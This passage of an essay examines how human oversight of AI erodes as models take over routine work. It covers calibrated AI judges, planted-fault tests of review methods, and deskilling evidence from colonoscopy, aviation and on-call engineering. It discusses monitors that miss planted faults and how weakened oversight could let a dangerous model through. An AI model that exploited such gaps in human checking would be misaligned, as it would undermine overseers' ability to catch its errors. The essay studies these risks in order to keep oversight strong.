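| Well-calibrated model | 60% | 10% | 0.120 |
| Overconfident model | 95% | 1% | 0.151 |
| Someone who always says 20% | None flagged | 20% | 0.160 |

Both models are right about 84 systems, but the overconfident one scores hardly better than someone who ignores the evidence and gives the average every time. A company could use the well-calibrated model's probabilities to decide which systems to examine further. If it used the overconfident model, it would probably stop looking at the eight dangerous systems that the model called 99% safe.

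The test would have to be large. Distinguishing a judge who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time takes roughly 290 cases each, or fewer if both judge the same cases. TASTE had only 92 pairs. Researchers would also have to keep finding new cases, because each new model needs testing and old answers end up in training data.

Another weakness of planted faults is that someone has to think of them. As a partial remedy, Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team have an agent hide errors in a body of research and another team try to find them with an agent's help. This would turn up errors that people would not have invented and show which review methods miss them. Even so, a model that caught all 100 planted faults could still miss about 3% of faults of the same kind. That may be good enough for sorting alerts, but it is a high rate for deciding whether to release a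 dangerous model.

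## What happens to human expertise when models take over routine cases?

Someone who approves a model's repair or checks its safety assessment needs skill of their own. People have mostly learned that skill by handling routine cases, which models take over first.

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and both jobs need skills that come from running the plant by hand. These skills fade with disuse, so an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after years of watching. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

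Monitoring an automated system is no easier, because people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator will have trouble telling which of the computer's decisions are wrong.

Bainbridge also saw why the damage might take years to appear. The people monitoring the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and the plants were "riding on their skills". Their successors would lack those skills. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

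The argument applies especially to tacit knowledge. A runbook survives without anyone using it, though it may go out of date. A fire officer, by contrast, learns how quickly smoke should turn white by putting out many ordinary fires. An officer who attended only unusual fires would have no sense of what is normal, and so might not notice when something doesn't fit.

Collins learned to discuss gravitational wave detectors from people who built them, without building any himself. Engineers might similarly be able to supervise repairs without doing any, if they learn from people who do. But if everyone in a field only supervises, they will have less and less first-hand experience to talk about.

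### What does an engineer learn by approving a fix?

Palcuie, the engineer who keeps Claude running, calls this the learning problem and says he hasn't resolved it. He asks what an engineer has learned after Claude finds the faulty code and suggests a rollback, the engineer approves it, and it works. He thinks senior engineers differ from others in their "scar tissue" from past outages and from watching colleagues debug, not in how clever they are.

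Junior engineers may no longer get to practice typing a rollback command under pressure in small incidents, and then be unprepared for a big one. Palcuie used to have newer engineers write the postmortem for an incident in which they had played a minor part, so that they would learn how the system fitted together. Claude now writes the first draft. Being woken at night also gives engineers a strong reason to fix the underlying cause of an incident, and Palcuie worries that they will lose that motivation.

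Human expertise can decline even when nobody is lazy. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) points out that accepting advice that is usually right makes sense in each case, but doing so removes the practice through which people become experts.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows how the same logic might affect an organisation. In its mathematical model, an organisation pays for only as much staff practice as seems worth the cost. With a mediocre automatic checker, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors, and still detects 75.0% when the checker first fails. With an excellent checker, it detects 99.3% but stops paying for routine practice, and detects only 21.5% when the checker fails. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and don't describe a real organisation. Palcuie faces a real version of the problem, because he has to repair Claude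 without its help when it goes down.

### Have doctors lost skill?

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used the software only on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

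The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, on days when they worked without it. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

However, the number of procedures also rose, from 795 to 1,382, after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found fewer growths. He also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

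The results with AI switched on are another reason for doubt. In those procedures, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the original 28.4%. If only their unaided skill had suffered, the AI-assisted rate should probably have been above 28.4%, since trials of such software have found an average gain of about eight points. A heavier workload could explain why both the assisted and unassisted rates were low. Doctors may also have come to rely on the software and searched less carefully even when it was on. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be chance.

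Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without AI, which is different from forgetting how to find adenomas. Replying to letters in the journal from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others, Budzyń's team said their study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

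| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the only clear change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall of up to about five points. These doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may never have come to depend on it.

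Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the Polish effect could be temporary and disappear once doctors no longer expect help. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in unaided detection, though doctors may improve over three years anyway.

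Research on pilots provides some evidence about the skills needed in an outage. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues found that pilots who relied on automation largely kept their manual skills but got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

The evidence is stronger that AI can stop beginners from acquiring a skill, because researchers have tested this in randomised experiments. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes one by Shen and Tamkin, in which 52 developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI averaged about 50% on a later quiz, compared with about 67% for those without it. The quiz measured early learning, so it doesn't show how the two groups would compare after a year on the job.

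### When the records dry up

When people stop handling routine cases, models also lose training data, because they learn from records of people's decisions. Suppose a company gets 1,000 alerts a year, and a model closes 900 of them and passes 100 to engineers. The next model's training log will then contain human decisions only on the 100 alerts that were difficult for the first model. If the first model wrongly dismissed 36 of the other 900 and nobody noticed, those mistakes will be logged as correct decisions, and the next model will learn to repeat them.

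The log would also stop showing changes in the team's standards. Approvals are a poor substitute for people's own decisions, since an engineer who checked every step and one who approved with little attention leave the same record.

The traces of people's failed attempts may be disappearing too. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao's signs of AI-assisted practice are more solutions accepted at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries during debugging. A record with these signs shows little of how the person reached the solution.

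A model's own records are in some ways better than an engineer's, because they can include every query it ran, even a check of a normal graph that an engineer's log would omit. Where outcomes are clear, as when payments recover, a model can also learn from them without needing a person's decision. Losing human records therefore matters most where expert opinion is the only measure, as with research proposals or an overall safety assessment.

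The company could send a random 5% of the model's 900 alerts to engineers, who would judge them before seeing the model's answers. Those 45 alerts would contain only about two of the 36 mistakes, which might reveal that there is a problem but not how large it is. Reviewing them would also give the engineers practice on ordinary cases.

### Ways of keeping skill

Some industries already require regular practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed nuclear reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

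The evidence that recent practice helps is reasonable but mostly observational. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor of manual landing skill than total experience. A company that requires recent practice also has to check that people do it. The US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, but in 2016 government auditors found that the regulator lacked a good way to know how often they did.

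On-call engineers could similarly spend some shifts handling ordinary alerts without the model. This would make some outages longer, though the company could limit the delay by turning the model on after a few minutes.

Drills are safer. Gan and Gan cite research in which medical students learned particular skills better from simulation with deliberate practice than from traditional clinical training. Software teams already have many of the tools they need, since those that introduce faults to test AI agents could also test engineers. But Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, and that learning to recognise known faults doesn't prepare people for unknown ones. She recommended practising general problem-solving strategies.

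Training also has to start before people need it. If people lose 10% of their ability each month and new training takes four months to have an effect, Gan and Gan calculate that a team would have to start about 37% above the level it needs, or it would fall below that level before the training took effect.

People can also learn from models, as Cho and colleagues found when a model wrote guidance for novice maths tutors. Whether learners can later manage alone depends on the kind of help the model provides. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice sessions but 17% worse in an exam without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that a version of the tutor designed to guide students largely avoided this harm.

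*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern among adults. In a study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it, and most of the gain remained after a week. The people who benefited most had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

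*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result. Medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans, and one group had AI help with the first 15, including the features the AI had measured and its estimate of the chance of cancer. These novices then got 87.7% of the next 15 right on their own, compared with 77.8% for novices who had worked alone throughout. The comparison group had no human teacher during these cases, so the result doesn't show that AI teaches better than an experienced doctor.

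Learning from one AI may also lead people to make the same mistakes. In another experiment, He and colleagues combined the unaided diagnoses of novices who had trained with AI into majority votes of three. The votes were right 73.3% of the time, 6.4 points below the 79.7% expected if the novices' errors had been independent. The shortfall was 5.1 points for novices trained without AI. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to have a single model train everyone who will later check that model's work.

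An engineer could therefore learn more by naming a likely cause before seeing the model's answer. If the outage is urgent, the engineer could do this in a review the next day. This takes time, though. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals and found that working in ways that preserved their understanding tended to mean getting less of the task done.

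### Which skills can people afford to lose?

Van de Sande and colleagues think "deskilling" is often the wrong word. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to other things, as they did with calculators and autopilots. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for growths might take more care to examine the whole bowel lining. In their view, this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

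Palcuie has a similar hope for his own job. He calls on-call work a tax on people whose systems can't run unattended, and would rather engineers spent the time preventing whole classes of incident. Engineers do learn from handling incidents at 3 a.m., but being woken up for them is a hard way to learn.

This view is right about many skills. An engineer can safely forget the syntax for searching logs, because they can look it up and will usually notice if they get it wrong. But they can't safely lose the habit of asking what else could have produced the same graph, because their approval is worth little without it. Nobody may notice the loss until a bad fix gets through, and the habit takes far too long to relearn during an outage.

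Researchers who assess whether models are safe may have little skill at the overall judgment, but running experiments teaches them which results to distrust. Agents now run more and more of those experiments, so researchers may lose that skill, which is the part of their judgment that has had the best feedback.
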